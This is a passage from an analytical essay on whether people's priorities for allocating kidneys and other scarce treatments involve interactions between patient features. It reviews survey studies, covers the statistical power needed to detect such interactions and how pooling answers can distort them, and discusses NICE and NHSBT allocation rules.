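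Extra weight for a type of patient is an interaction if it multiplies the value of the benefit, but not if it adds a fixed amount. Suppose a treatment gives a patient either 2 or 10 QALYs. If being young adds a bonus worth 1 QALY, the totals become 3 and 11. If every QALY counts 1.5 times for a young patient, the totals become 3 and 15, so youth adds 1 in the first case and 5 in the second. The small weights that Lancsar and colleagues found are therefore some evidence against large multipliers for age and severity. However, Norman (2012), in *Outcome Valuation in the Economic Evaluation of Healthcare*, suggests that their choice of features and how they calculated weights may have affected the result.

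Norman, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Efficiency and Equity*, found that people put a relatively high value on health gains for nonsmokers and carers. These values are also averages, so they do not show whether, for instance, smoking matters more when the patient is young.

*Towards machine learning for moral choice analysis in health economics* (Smeele, Chorus and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 277 studies of moral decisions, choice models and machine learning. All the health studies with hypothetical choices calculated scores by adding terms with one weight each. Such a sum can include a product, like yd in the worked example, but only if the researcher adds it. Only one study added a different decision rule, a penalty for trade-offs that people consider taboo. This penalty would be an interaction if it applied only when lower taxes came with more deaths.

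Smeele and colleagues argue that standard models also miss social norms, emotions and mental shortcuts, and that these omissions could mislead policymakers. They recommend using machine learning to find better formulas. Their evidence that machine learning predicts better comes from studies of choices in general, so it does not show how much it would improve predictions of moral choices.

### A test with eight kidney patients

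Freedman and colleagues provide enough detail to test for interactions directly. They asked 289 people to choose between kidney patients who were 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. Each person judged all 28 pairs of the eight possible patients, giving 8,092 answers.

Their separate scores for the eight patients are free to show any interaction. After taking natural logarithms, the penalty for drinking is the difference in points between a light drinker and an otherwise identical heavy drinker:

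| Patient | Score, light drinker | Score, heavy drinker | Penalty in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, healthy | 1.00 | 0.103 | 2.27 |
| 30, cancer in remission | 0.236 | 0.0357 | 1.89 |
| 70, healthy | 0.0700 | 0.0113 | 1.82 |
| 70, cancer in remission | 0.0241 | 0.00277 | 2.16 |

The average penalty is 2.08 points for the young and 1.99 for the old. These correspond to choosing the light drinker 89% and 88% of the time, so drinking matters about equally at both ages. If we treat all the answers as independent, the difference of 0.09 points has a 95% margin of error of about 0.2. That margin is rough because each person gave 28 answers, but it suggests that any average interaction between age and drinking is small. The interactions of cancer with age and with drinking are even closer to zero.

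The four penalties do differ, though. Among healthy patients, drinking counts more heavily against the young than the old, while among patients who have had cancer it counts more heavily against the old. Each bad feature counts most against a patient when the other two features are both good or both bad. This three-way interaction is too large to be due to chance if the answers are independent.

As in the driverless-car dilemmas, pooling the answers of people who disagree could create this pattern. People with different priorities still agree on choosing the young, healthy light drinker, who is at least as good as every rival on every feature, and on rejecting the old heavy drinker with a history of cancer. They disagree more about the patients in between, which pulls those patients' scores closer together. For example, suppose a third of respondents care only about age, a third only about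 drinking and a third only about cancer, and each gives that one feature 4 points. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to all their answers would give a penalty of about 0.79 points for a patient's first or third bad feature but only 0.71 for the second.

An additive model fits the eight scores very well. With penalties of 2.43 points for being old, 2.04 for drinking and 1.25 for cancer, it comes within about 0.12 points of every score and ranks the patients in the same order. Freedman and colleagues' linear model has almost identical penalties, once we correct an apparent mistake in the order of its printed scores.

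The researchers used the scores to break ties in a simulated kidney exchange, where patients swap willing but incompatible donors. When they replaced the scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order, the results barely changed. So an interaction that doesn't change the order of patients would make little practical difference in that system. But the scores are group averages, and individual respondents could have had interactions that cancelled out.

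### Ranking and rating sixteen patients

The psychologist Adrian Furnham has run a long series of experiments in which people judge 16 patients, one for each combination of four two-valued features. Unlike the 18 pairs in the cancer experiment, this design can test every interaction among the features.

In *Patient characteristics and the allocation of scarce medical resources*, Furnham, Thomas and Petrides (2002) asked 130 British adults to rank patients for a place on a kidney machine. The patients differed in gender, extraversion, intelligence and history of mental illness. Mental illness had by far the largest effect, a difference of about five places in the ranking. The researchers reported interactions in two of the six possible pairs of features, as well as a three-way and a four-way interaction.

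One of the two-way interactions was between gender and extraversion. In the average ranks below, a lower number means higher priority:

| | Extravert | Introvert | Cost of introversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 7.58 | 9.28 | 1.70 |
| Men | 8.41 | 8.73 | 0.32 |

The descriptions of the patients may explain much of this difference. Six of the eight less intelligent patients were described as having "average" intelligence. The other two, an introverted woman and an extraverted man who both had a history of mental illness, were described as having "limited" intelligence, and they ranked last and second to last. Their low ranks make introversion look worse for women and better for men. If we leave out the less intelligent patients with a history of mental illness, the difference between women and men in how far introversion lowers a patient's rank falls from 1.4 places to 0.6.

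The other interaction was between extraversion and intelligence. Being highly intelligent improved an extravert's rank by 1.4 places and an introvert's by 2.3. The wording does not explain this gap, because it is just as large among patients without mental illness, none of whom had "limited" intelligence. Within that group, the interaction is about the same for women and men, so the three-way interaction may come from the wording. But no patient could rank above first, and the intelligent extraverts were already near the top, so the two-way interaction could come from the scale.

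Furnham, Petrides and Callahan (2011), in *Prioritizing Patients for Surgery*, used ratings instead of ranks. They asked 114 people to rate 16 women from 1 to 7 for a kidney transplant, for in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and for cosmetic nose surgery. The women differed in marital status, income, smoking and history of mental illness. Averaged over the three treatments, the six two-way interactions were:

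| Features | Effect size | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking and mental illness | 0.23 | Yes |
| Marital status and smoking | 0.05 | Yes |
| Marital status and mental illness | 0.04 | Yes |
| Income and mental illness | 0.01 | No |
| Income and marital status | 0.00 | No |
| Income and smoking | 0.00 | No |

The effect size is the share of variance that an interaction explains after the other effects are set aside. On the same measure, the main effects of the four features ranged from 0.21 for income to 0.46 for smoking. Income had a clear effect but did not interact with any other patient feature.

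The largest interaction came mainly from IVF, where a history of mental illness lowered the ratings of nonsmokers more than those of smokers. It also lowered married women's ratings more than single women's. Both results could arise because average ratings for IVF were near the bottom of the scale, between about 2.3 and 3.5, so the already lower ratings of smokers and single women had less room to fall.

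For kidney transplants alone, the evidence is weak. Marital status interacted with mental illness, with an effect size of 0.04, but when the researchers examined the groups separately, they found no significant preference in any of them. The interaction between smoking and mental illness was the same size and narrowly missed statistical significance. (The paper prints a p-value of .50, but the test result implies .05.)

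### When the treatment or the danger changes

The clearest reversals appeared when the situation changed for every patient at once. Furnham and colleagues (2011) found that people favoured married women over single women for kidney transplants (3.75 to 3.62) and IVF (3.51 to 2.36), but favoured single women for nose surgery (3.17 to 3.00). The researchers had predicted this because they expected participants to think that a married patient was more likely to have dependents and that nose surgery could help a single patient find a partner.

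Similarly, mental illness lowered the average rating for IVF from 3.39 to 2.48 but made no significant difference to the ratings for the other two treatments.

A curved response scale could not turn a preference for married women into a preference for single women. However, the reversal is small, and it depends on the treatment, which is the same for everyone on the list. A hospital could handle it with a separate set of fixed weights for each treatment, without making the weight of one fact about a patient depend on another.

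In *Moral Dilemmas in Hospitals*, Navarick and Moreno (2022) found a larger change when they varied the danger. They asked 431 US college students to imagine an emergency department after a mass shooting, where two victims needed immediate treatment but only one could have it. The students then imagined two patients who might fall without help getting to the bathroom. The risk of falling was high in one version and moderate in another.

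In each situation, students rated from 0 to 5 how likely they were to choose each of two patients, an 8-year-old girl and an 80-year-old woman. In the emergency department, the girl averaged 4.16 and the woman 2.52. Students showed no preference when the risk of falling was high, and they favored the woman when it was moderate, rating her 3.73 and the girl 3.39. Ratings of how much each patient deserved help followed the same pattern.

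The reversal is less certain than the loss of the original preference. Everyone judged the situations in the same order, starting with the emergency, so some students may have favoured the older woman later to make up for their earlier choice. Some of the reported spreads are also too wide for a scale that stops at 5, so the data seem to contain typing errors. In the ratings of likely choices, the error probably raised the girl's average in the last situation, so correcting it would make the reversal larger. In the ratings of deservingness, the error probably raised the woman's average instead.

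An additive score for age and danger could not produce a reversal, because the danger is the same for both patients. But age may have been a proxy for two other features. A child who dies loses more years of life, while an 80-year-old who falls may be more likely to suffer a serious injury. Students who gave fixed weights to these two features would favour the child in the emergency department and could favour the woman in the hospital room.

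The pattern for kinship was different, as lower stakes weakened the preference for a relative without reversing it. Students were more likely to choose a teenage cousin than a teenage stranger in the emergency department (4.03 versus 2.66). They still preferred the cousin when the risk of falling was moderate (3.88 versus 3.13), but they no longer rated the cousin as significantly more deserving.

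### Dependents and the patient's age

None of these studies reports an estimate of the interaction between dependents and age that two of the kidney interviewees described. A 2002 experiment by Furnham, Thomson and McClelland, described in the 2011 study, has the closest design. Participants ranked 16 patients for a heart transplant, IVF and nose surgery. The patients differed in age, income, smoking and whether they had children. Because the design crosses age with having children, it could test the interaction directly, but the 2011 study's summary reports only that people favoured young patients and parents, and that being a parent mattered more for heart transplants and IVF than for nose surgery.

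Other studies have included the patient's age or dependents, but not both. Norman quotes a 2005 review which concluded that health gains seem to count for more when the patient has dependents. But most of those studies examine one trade-off at a time, so we can't tell from them whether the extra value depends on the patient's age. Freedman and colleagues came close to testing this. Before designing their eight patients, they asked 100 people which features a kidney policy should consider. Age came up 80 times and dependents 18 times. The researchers kept only the top three categories, so they left out dependents, which ranked fourth.

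Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked people to choose between a kidney patient with more dependents and one with a longer life expectancy. Without feedback on their values, participants chose the patient with the longer life expectancy 45% of the time on average. Every patient was 40 years old, which kept participants from guessing at other differences but meant the study could not test the effect of age.

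The study does avoid one problem with the interviews by defining dependents as children under 18 who relied on the patient for at least half their support. It also stated each patient's life expectancy. Repeating its questions with patients aged 60 would therefore be a simpler version of the experiment outlined earlier, which states the children's ages.

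## Can interactions be learned from people's choices, and do they improve prediction?

Few studies of patients have measured interactions, partly because a varying weight takes more data to estimate than a fixed one. Some common ways of collecting and analysing answers can hide an interaction, or make one appear that no respondent has. Among flexible models fitted to individual people's choices, those that allow interactions have predicted at best slightly better than those that don't.

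### How many answers an interaction needs

As a rule of thumb, detecting an interaction half the size of a main effect takes 16 times as much data as detecting the main effect. The statistician Andrew Gelman derives this in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023).

Suppose a survey collects N ratings of patients. Half of the patients have dependents, and half of each group are young. Ratings vary around their averages with a standard deviation of σ. The main effect of dependents is the difference between two averages of N/2 ratings each, so its standard error, or typical random error, is:

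√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

The interaction contrast between dependents and age combines four averages of only N/4 ratings each:

√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

The interaction therefore has twice the random error. If it is also half as large, its ratio to the error is a quarter as large. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings, so detecting the interaction equally well takes 4² = 16 times as many.

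Gelman chose "half" as a reasonable default for effects that are fairly stable across groups. Other sizes give very different answers:

| Points for dependents, young | Points for dependents, old | Main effect | Interaction | Data needed, compared with the main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 16 times |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 4 times |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | The same |

The last row shows the worked example, in which dependents count fully for the young and not at all for the old. This interaction is as easy to detect as the average effect of dependents. The view that two interviewees in the kidney study described is therefore among the easier interactions to detect, though a mild version of it would be hard to detect.

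A study large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a main effect has only about a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half that size. When it does detect one, the estimate is on average more than three times the true value.

The statistics blog Data Colada instead compares the required sample size with that of an earlier study of one group. Suppose 100 people were enough to show that dependents matter for young patients. Showing the difference between young and old patients would take 800 people if the effect is 70% smaller for old patients, and 400 if it disappears.

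Interactions are harder to detect from a single person's choices. Suppose someone answers 400 questions about pairs of random patients, each equally likely to be young or old and to have dependents or not. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the standard error of the interaction is at least 0.28 points. At best, a one-point interaction would then be detected about 94% of the time, and a 0.4-point interaction about 29% of the time.

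The number of possible interactions adds to the problem. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) described kidney patients by eight features, which form 28 pairs. A model with one weight per feature and one per pair has 36 weights. Each session included fewer than 50 questions that were not repeats, so someone who completed three sessions gave about four such answers per weight. One weight per pair is the minimum, but if each feature had three values and could have any pattern of effects, each pair would need four weights, or 112 for all the pairs.

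Testing all 28 pairs at the 5% level would also give a 76% chance of at least one false positive, assuming independent tests and no real interactions.

### When the data or the model rules interactions out

More answers do not help if, as in Shavit's example, the survey leaves out combinations needed to separate an interaction from a main effect. Suppose researchers leave out old patients with dependents because they seem unrealistic. The remaining patients in the worked example have scores of 0 (old, no dependents), 2 (young, no dependents) and 3 (young, dependents). An additive model with 2 points for youth and 1 for dependents fits all three exactly, but it would give an old patient with dependents 1 point when the true score is 0.

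Keswani and Cousins's team avoided this by drawing the features of most patients independently and at random, so every combination could occur.

A model that includes an interaction is easy to misread, even with complete data. If we code youth and dependents as 0 or 1, the weight on dependents is their effect for old patients, which is 0 in the worked example. If we code them as −0.5 and 0.5, the weight is the average effect, 0.5. Someone who mistook the 0 for an average would conclude that dependents do not matter. A reader of Gelman's post describes this kind of error in a study of hospital safety. The estimates implied that leadership mattered in small hospitals and had no effect in large ones, but the researchers concluded that it mattered in general.

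A more basic problem affects models that receive only the differences between two patients' features. In the worked example, a patient with dependents faces a patient of the same age who has waited five years longer:

| | Difference in age | Difference in dependents | Difference in waiting | Difference in yd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both young | 0 | 1 | −5 years | 1 |
| Both old | 0 | 1 | −5 years | 0 |

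The two pairs have the same values in the first three columns, so any model that uses only those columns, whether linear or a neural network, must make the same prediction for both. Multiplying age by dependents for each patient before subtracting solves this, and gives the last column. Multiplying the differences instead would not work, because the result would be 0 for both pairs. In other pairs, it would stay the same if the patients swapped places, so it could not consistently favour one patient.

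Models of choice are commonly fitted using only the differences between the options' features. Baharav and colleagues fitted each person's weights this way in all five of their datasets, including the kidney data. If an option's score is linear in its features, this loses no information needed to compare the options, but the fitted weights cannot show whether the score is linear.

### Pooling people who add

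Combining many people's answers reduces random error but can create interactions that no individual has. This can happen when people have different priorities, as in the earlier examples, but also when they agree on every priority and differ only in how consistently they choose.

Suppose dependents and a long wait are each worth 1 point to half of the respondents and 3 points to the other half. Everyone adds. The rival has neither advantage:

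| Patient | Chosen by the first half | Chosen by the second half | Pooled | Lead implied by the pooled answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One advantage | 73% | 95% | 84% | 1.67 |
| Both advantages | 88% | 99.8% | 94% | 2.74 |

In an additive model, two advantages worth 1.67 points each should give a lead of 3.34. The pooled lead is 0.6 points lower, so the advantages seem to weaken each other.

The cause is the order of two steps. Each person's points go through the logistic curve before the pooling averages them, and the average of two points on a curve is generally not on the curve. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* states the exact condition. For each question, the pooled lead is:

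pooled lead = log odds of the average of everyone's choice probabilities

An additive, linear score can reproduce the pooled answers only if this quantity is linear in the feature differences across all the questions. The pooled answers may not fit any such score, even if each respondent's own answers do.

Sometimes no score fits the choices. In the example, a patient with both advantages would also be chosen over a patient with one of them 84% of the time. Adding the lead of one advantage over none to the lead of two over one gives 3.34, but comparing two with none directly gives 2.74. Adding an interaction cannot remove this conflict, so the conflict is a useful sign that pooling may be the cause.

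*AllotNet* (2026), which proposes a model of moral judgments about humanitarian aid, cites a related result by Siththaranjan and colleagues. When people's preferences depend on something missing from the model's inputs, a pooled Bradley–Terry model learns a version of the Borda count, a voting method that scores each option by how many others it beats. The scores then depend partly on which other options the survey includes.

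Fitting a separate model to each person avoids the problem but leaves few answers per model. A compromise is a mixture model, which assumes that respondents belong to a few groups and estimates the groups and their weights together. *AllotNet* lists mixture models among the proposed remedies, along with gated models, in which the weights vary with the case. Gated models can represent real interactions, but a researcher who fits one to pooled answers still has to check that individual people's weights vary with the case.

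### Models that can represent an interaction

Once researchers have enough answers from one person, the simplest way to include an interaction is to add a product term such as yd to a linear model. The term's weight is easy to interpret, and a penalty on large weights can keep the model from fitting noise. But researchers have to choose which products to include or include them all.

A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether patient A is young and, if so, whether patient A has dependents. This structure represents interactions naturally, but it is inefficient for adding up separate effects. To reproduce a sum of five yes-or-no features exactly, a tree may need a separate branch for each of the 32 combinations, and each branch is fitted to only a fraction of people's choices. A random forest averages many trees, which makes the predictions more stable but harder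 to explain.

Neural networks can learn interactions that researchers haven't specified in advance, but they have many more weights to estimate, and those weights do not correspond to reasons a person would recognise.

Cousins and colleagues designed their two-stage model to allow some interactions while staying readable. It turns each feature's value into points, then adds the points and compares the patients.

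The model starts from the condition for additivity, that the effects of two separate changes are enough to work out the effect of making both. In the worked example, people choose a young patient with dependents over an otherwise identical patient without them 73% of the time, and a young patient with a longer wait over an otherwise identical one with a shorter wait 68% of the time. In log-odds, these advantages are about 1 and 0.75, which add up to 1.75, so people should choose a young patient with both advantages over one with neither 85% of the time.

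The two-stage model treats one or more features as context and requires this only for changes that don't alter the context. The researchers call this conditionally interactive compositionality. If age is the context, dependents and waiting must combine in this way within each age group, but the number of points for each can differ between young and old patients. In the worked example, an old patient gains nothing from dependents, so the figures are 50% for dependents alone and 68% for both advantages.

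Together with three general conditions on choices, this yields the formula:

P(A over B) = σ( Σᵢ [hᵢ(aᵢ; a꜀) − hᵢ(bᵢ; b꜀)] )

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the two patients' values on feature i, and a꜀ and b꜀ are their values on the context features. The function hᵢ gives the points for feature i in that context, and σ is an S-shaped curve such as the logistic function. With age as the context, the function for dependents gives a patient with dependents 1 point if they are young and 0 if they are old.

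Each patient's points depend only on that patient's own features, so the formula excludes closeness rules like the one in the kidney interviews.

Requiring comparisons to chain together consistently rules them out. The researchers show that without this condition, a similar-looking formula could describe almost any choices. For example, if the possible patients were given scores of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, every pair would have a unique difference, and a function of that difference could assign the pair any probability.

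### The two-stage model on kidney choices

Cousins and colleagues tested the model on two sets of choices about which patient should get a kidney. In Study One, 15 people compared patients who differed in dependents, decades of life gained, drinking and crimes. In Study Two, 40 people compared patients who differed in elderly dependents, life-years gained, waiting time, working hours and obesity. After the researchers removed repeated questions, each person had an average of about 383 answers in Study One and about 330 in Study Two. Each model learned from 70% of one person's answers and predicted the rest, and the researchers repeated this with 20 random splits.

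| Model | Can it represent interactions? | Accuracy, Study One | Accuracy, Study Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on feature differences | No | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Additive model with curves | No | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Decision tree | Yes | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Random forest | Yes | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Neural network | Yes | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Bradley–Terry with scores from a neural network | Yes | 0.90 | 0.78 |
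| Two-stage model | Yes, with one context feature | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The two-stage model matched logistic regression in Study One and beat it by one percentage point in Study Two. A second version, trained to minimise a different measure of error, scored 0.90 in Study One and 0.89 in Study Two, the same as logistic regression. The more flexible models mostly did worse, which is unsurprising with so little data. The neural network in Study Two, for example, had to learn about 230 weights from about 230 answers.

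Even the one-point gain may not come from interactions. The two-stage model also allows curves and thresholds, which logistic regression does not, and the researchers did not test a version without interactions on the real data. The additive model with curves is a poor substitute for that test, because it did worse than straight lines. The two-stage model had a larger advantage, 0.89 to 0.85, on choices by five simulated decision-makers, but it used no context feature for those, so the improvement cannot have come from interactions.

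For each real participant, the researchers set aside a fifth of the training answers and chose the context feature that best predicted them. They therefore had about 50 answers for choosing among four or five candidates. At 90% accuracy, a score based on 50 answers has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so the selected feature could easily be the wrong one. With one context feature, the model also covers only three of the six possible pairwise interactions in Study One and four of the ten in Study Two.

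The most interesting individual result is from participant P4 in Study One, for whom life gained counted only when the patient had no dependents. Going from no dependents to one also made much more difference to P4's choices than going from one to two. The two-stage model predicted 78% of these choices, compared with 76% for logistic regression and 70% for a decision tree. The tree found the same interaction, which gives it some support, but the tree and the two-stage model were fitted to the same answers.

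Two percentage points is only about two answers in a test set of 115, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence that P4 chose this way. A researcher could check more directly, without fitting any model, by looking at the questions in which both patients had dependents, which were about four in every nine. If the interaction is real, P4 should have ignored differences in life gained in those questions.

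P4's pattern is also the opposite of one from the kidney interviews, where a participant thought ten extra years would matter more to a patient with a child. Pooling data from these two people could hide both interactions.

### Squared terms, product terms and lost welfare

A larger comparison appeared in August 2026. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* asks whether linear scores are good enough for each person in four datasets. The researchers fitted a linear model and a quadratic one, which adds the square of each feature, to four-fifths of a person's answers and tested it on the remainder, in rotation:

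| Dataset | Answers per person | Accuracy, linear | Accuracy, with squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 480 | 87.8% | 89.1% |
| Food donations | 45 | 79.5% | 77.6% |
| Moral Machine | 69 | 60.1% | 58.6% |
| Preferences between AI responses | 57 | 74.5% | 77.3% |

On the kidney data, adding squared terms improved predictions for 56 of 77 people. A squared term allows a feature's effect to be nonlinear, but doesn't make that effect depend on other features, so the result is evidence against linearity but not against additivity.

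The researchers tested product terms only on the Moral Machine data, where adding them lowered accuracy from 60.1% to 58.1%. With 20 types of character, there are 190 products to estimate from about 55 training answers per person. Predicting 50% every time would have given a log loss (a measure that penalizes confident mistakes) of 0.693. Even the linear model did worse than that, at 1.005, and the model with products scored 1.976. Such a test would probably miss even large interactions, so the failure of product terms here is weak evidence about whether people's weights vary.

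The kidney data would allow a much better test. Each person gave about 480 answers, and the five features form only ten pairs, so a model with every product would have 15 weights, or 20 with squares. Comparing models with and without the products, while keeping the squares in both, would distinguish interactions from curved effects of single features.

The same research estimates how much welfare a system loses by using linear scores when people's true scores include squared terms. It defines welfare as the benefit people get from the system's decisions, compared with choosing at random. The estimated loss is 1.1% of the possible welfare on the kidney data and at most 4.0% on the other three datasets.

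These figures concern curves, but a similar calculation can be done for the worked example, which has eight kinds of patient, defined by age, dependents and waiting time. The closest additive scores pick the wrong patient in one of the 28 possible pairs, when a young patient with dependents is compared with a young patient who has waited longer. The loss is 1.0% of the possible welfare. A loss this small makes the interaction look unimportant, but the scores pick the wrong patient every time that pair occurs.

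### People who change their answers

No model can predict every choice if people answer the same question differently on different days. Keswani and Cousins's study of eight features measured how often this happens. Of 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions within two weeks. Each session contained 60 comparisons, including six that appeared twice in every session.

In the study, people departed from their own most common answer between 6% and 20% of the time on average, depending on the question. The rate was lowest when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and considerably higher when the advantages were more evenly divided.

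These numbers limit how accurate predictions can be. A fixed prediction does best by always giving each person's usual answer, which would be right 80% to 94% of the time on the repeated questions. The true limit for predicting new answers is somewhat lower, because the usual answer is known only in hindsight. For example, someone who tossed a coin for each of ten repetitions would still match their own usual answer 62% of the time on average.

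The August 2026 comparison found a similar ceiling of 93.1% for repeated kidney questions, on which the linear model was right 89.9% of the time and the quadratic model 92.5%. When a model predicted one answer to a repeated question, it had usually already learned from the same person's other answers to it, and a flexible model can do well on a few familiar questions without having the right rule for new ones. The small gap between these scores and the ceiling therefore may not mean that there is almost no room for interactions. Repeated questions made up only 23% of the data, and nobody knows the ceiling for the rest.

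Instability also makes interactions harder to detect, because interactions show up in close choices, where people are least consistent. In the worked example, the reversal depends on whether the wait matters slightly less or slightly more than dependents.

Pooling one person's answers across sessions can also create false interactions. If someone chooses carefully in one session and carelessly in the next, their answers resemble those of two respondents with different levels of consistency, so pooling the sessions can produce the same misleading pattern as pooling people. Estimating the weights separately for each session would help detect this, but would leave even fewer answers per weight.

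Keswani and colleagues found that some participants' fitted weights changed considerably between sessions, while others came to rely more on their most important feature. Predictions were wrong 5 to 16 percentage points more often, depending on the type of model, for people whose answers and fitted models were both unstable than for people whose answers and models were both stable. A change may reflect tiredness or a considered change of mind, and researchers cannot tell which from choices alone.

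The results also support fitting models to individuals. The researchers trained GPT-2, an early language model, on half of everyone's answers, pooled. It made more errors in every group of participants than neural networks each trained on one person's answers.

### Linear scores against people's own explanations

Explanations of choices might reveal interactions that the choices alone are too noisy to show. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models that read such explanations could outperform a linear score.

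The 26 participants, recruited from academic communities, compared the results of whole allocation systems rather than individual patients. Each option listed six outcomes, such as the average life-years gained per donor heart, the survival rate on the waiting list and the transplant rate for disadvantaged patients. An algorithm chose each question based on earlier answers and needed about 40 questions per person to estimate the six weights. Participants then answered ten random test questions. The linear scores predicted 75.8% of these answers, or 80.0% without the cases that participants had called too close to decide.

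Half of the participants had also explained some of their choices. For these 13 people, the researchers compared the linear score with three ways of using a language model, each tried with three different models:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear score | 82.3% |
| Language model with the person's answers and explanations | 64.6% to 73.1% |
| Language model that also receives the linear score | 72.3% to 79.2% |
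| Linear score for clear choices, language model for close ones | 74.6% to 77.7% |

None of the combinations beat the linear score, so Zilberstein and colleagues used the linear scores alone to design an allocation policy. The last row differs from the first only in close choices, so even the best language model got six more of those wrong, out of 130 answers in total.

The study is weak evidence about interactions. The gap between the linear score and the best language-model result is four answers out of 130, and two of the three language models were small. A language model can also fail to predict someone's choices for reasons unrelated to interactions, such as misjudging how much the person cares about each outcome. Because the options were whole systems, nobody had to say whether a patient's age should affect the importance of dependents.

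Zilberstein and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for using linear scores. They prove that if people's scores can follow any rule in which more of a good outcome is never worse, the information needed to find the best compromise between just two people can grow exponentially with the number of outcomes. But a score with a few interactions is far simpler than an arbitrary rule.

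## Which interactions should a decision rule keep?

A model built to predict choices should include any interaction that improves its predictions. A rule for allocating kidneys needs a stricter standard, because people's choices reflect mistakes and prejudices as well as principles.

In the driverless-car dilemmas, people excused children who crossed illegally, which is easy to justify because a young child may not understand traffic signals. When there was no signal, people also gave women and athletes, but not men and large people, the benefit of the doubt, and it is hard to think of a good reason for that. Someone predicting people's answers would want to keep both patterns, but someone programming a car could reasonably keep only the leniency towards children.

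### Telling principles from biases

One test is whether people still endorse an interaction once they know the relevant facts and have thought about it. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, propose using software to predict how people would judge if they were informed, rational and impartial. Their method includes asking people which features should and should not affect who gets a kidney. In preliminary surveys, the vast majority said that race, gender, religion and wealth should not affect it. An interaction that gives men less benefit of the doubt would therefore fail by the standards of many of the people whose judgments show it.

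Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg also suggest checking for confusion by showing people patients who differ in three, six or nine features. If a feature gets a lot of weight only when there are nine, people may be overwhelmed. They admit that confusion may be hard to distinguish from real dependence on context, since the extra features are part of the context. The check is clearer for a specific interaction. If someone believes that dependents matter only for young patients, that interaction should appear even when the profiles list only age, dependents and waiting time.

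Another test is whether people can give a reason that also covers new cases, because otherwise it is hard to tell whether they made the reason up afterwards as an excuse. If children deserve leniency because they may not know better, an adult with severe dementia should get it too, and a 17-year-old should get less than a younger child. Someone who presumes that men are crossing illegally might say that men break traffic laws more often, but that reason would also justify presuming guilt in any group with a higher rate of offending, which many people would reject.

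A rule can also be unfair to a group even if everyone accepts the reasons behind it. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg give the example of postal codes, which correlate with race and wealth, so a rule that uses them may disadvantage a group it never mentions. Interactions can make such unfairness harder to notice. If a rule adds a point for women without children and subtracts one for women with children, its average effect on women may be zero. Anyone checking the rule for fairness would need to look at each combination separately.

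### Counting dependents only for young patients

The kidney interviewees who held this view stated it openly, so it was not a hidden bias. But participants in Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's surveys disagreed about whether dependents should count at all, so a designer would need to settle that question first.

If dependents do count, the likely reason for their interaction with the patient's age is that young children need care. That reason applies equally to a 65-year-old raising an eight-year-old grandchild, but a rule that counted dependents only for young patients would give the grandparent no credit for the child. People who favor the interaction for this reason should therefore prefer a rule that counts children who need care, whatever the patient's age.

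That rule would also be fairer to older parents and to grandparents who are raising children. It would still favour parents over people without children, which some would consider unfair, but that objection applies to any rule that counts dependents. Replacing the interaction with a better feature is therefore the best way to respect the interviewees' principle.

Other interactions are harder to replace with an additive rule. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest that having several children might count for less, or not at all, if the patient has a conviction for child abuse. An additive rule could subtract points for the conviction, but it would subtract just as many from a convicted patient with no children. The children may not benefit from this parent's survival, which is a clear reason for the interaction and also applies to new cases, such as a parent who has abandoned the family.

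### Severity and health gains in England

NICE, which recommends treatments for England's health service, normally gives every QALY the same weight. Its severity modifier makes an exception by giving health gains more weight when the illness is severe. The modifier depends on how many QALYs patients can expect to lose under current care, compared with people of the same age and sex in the general population. The absolute shortfall is the number of QALYs lost, and the proportional shortfall is the share lost:

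| Weight on each QALY gained | Proportional shortfall | Absolute shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than 0.85 | Less than 12 |
| 1.2 | 0.85 to 0.95 | 12 to 18 |
| 1.7 | At least 0.95 | At least 18 |

If the two measures give different weights, the higher one applies. This helps older patients, because someone who would otherwise expect only 5 more QALYs cannot lose 12, but qualifies for a weight of 1.2 by losing 4.25 of them.

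The modifier is an interaction because severity multiplies the gain instead of adding a fixed amount. For some highly specialised treatments, NICE also raises the weight on each QALY from 1 to 3 as the gain per patient rises from 10 to 30 QALYs. This weight is a nonlinearity, not an interaction, because it depends only on the size of the gain.

NICE's standard for such exceptions, which resembles the tests above, is that they should be "morally and ethically supported by reason, coherence, and available evidence". The evidence has been the weakest part. The severity modifier replaced extra weight for treatments at the end of life, and the Office of Health Economics notes that UK studies of public preferences typically did not support that earlier weighting.

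In a public dialogue about severe disease organised by NICE, very few participants had realised that paying for a new treatment displaces other care. Learning this significantly changed their views, and many took a more nuanced view of when severity should carry extra weight. A survey that didn't mention this displacement might have recorded a preference that people would later revise on reflection.

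### Tissue match and age in the UK

The UK's rules for kidneys contain an interaction between two facts about the same option. For most patients, NHSBT's *Kidney Transplantation* (2024), the allocation policy of the national transplant service, ranks candidates for each kidney by points. A day of waiting is worth 1 point at any age, but the points for a good tissue match depend on the patient's age:

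- Full match: 1200 × cos(age/18) + 2300
- Close match: 750 × cos(age/18) + 1500
- Poor match: 400 × sin(age/50)

With angles in radians, the advantage of a full match over a poor one is:

| Patient's age | Extra points for a full match | Equivalent in waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2,677 | 7.3 years |
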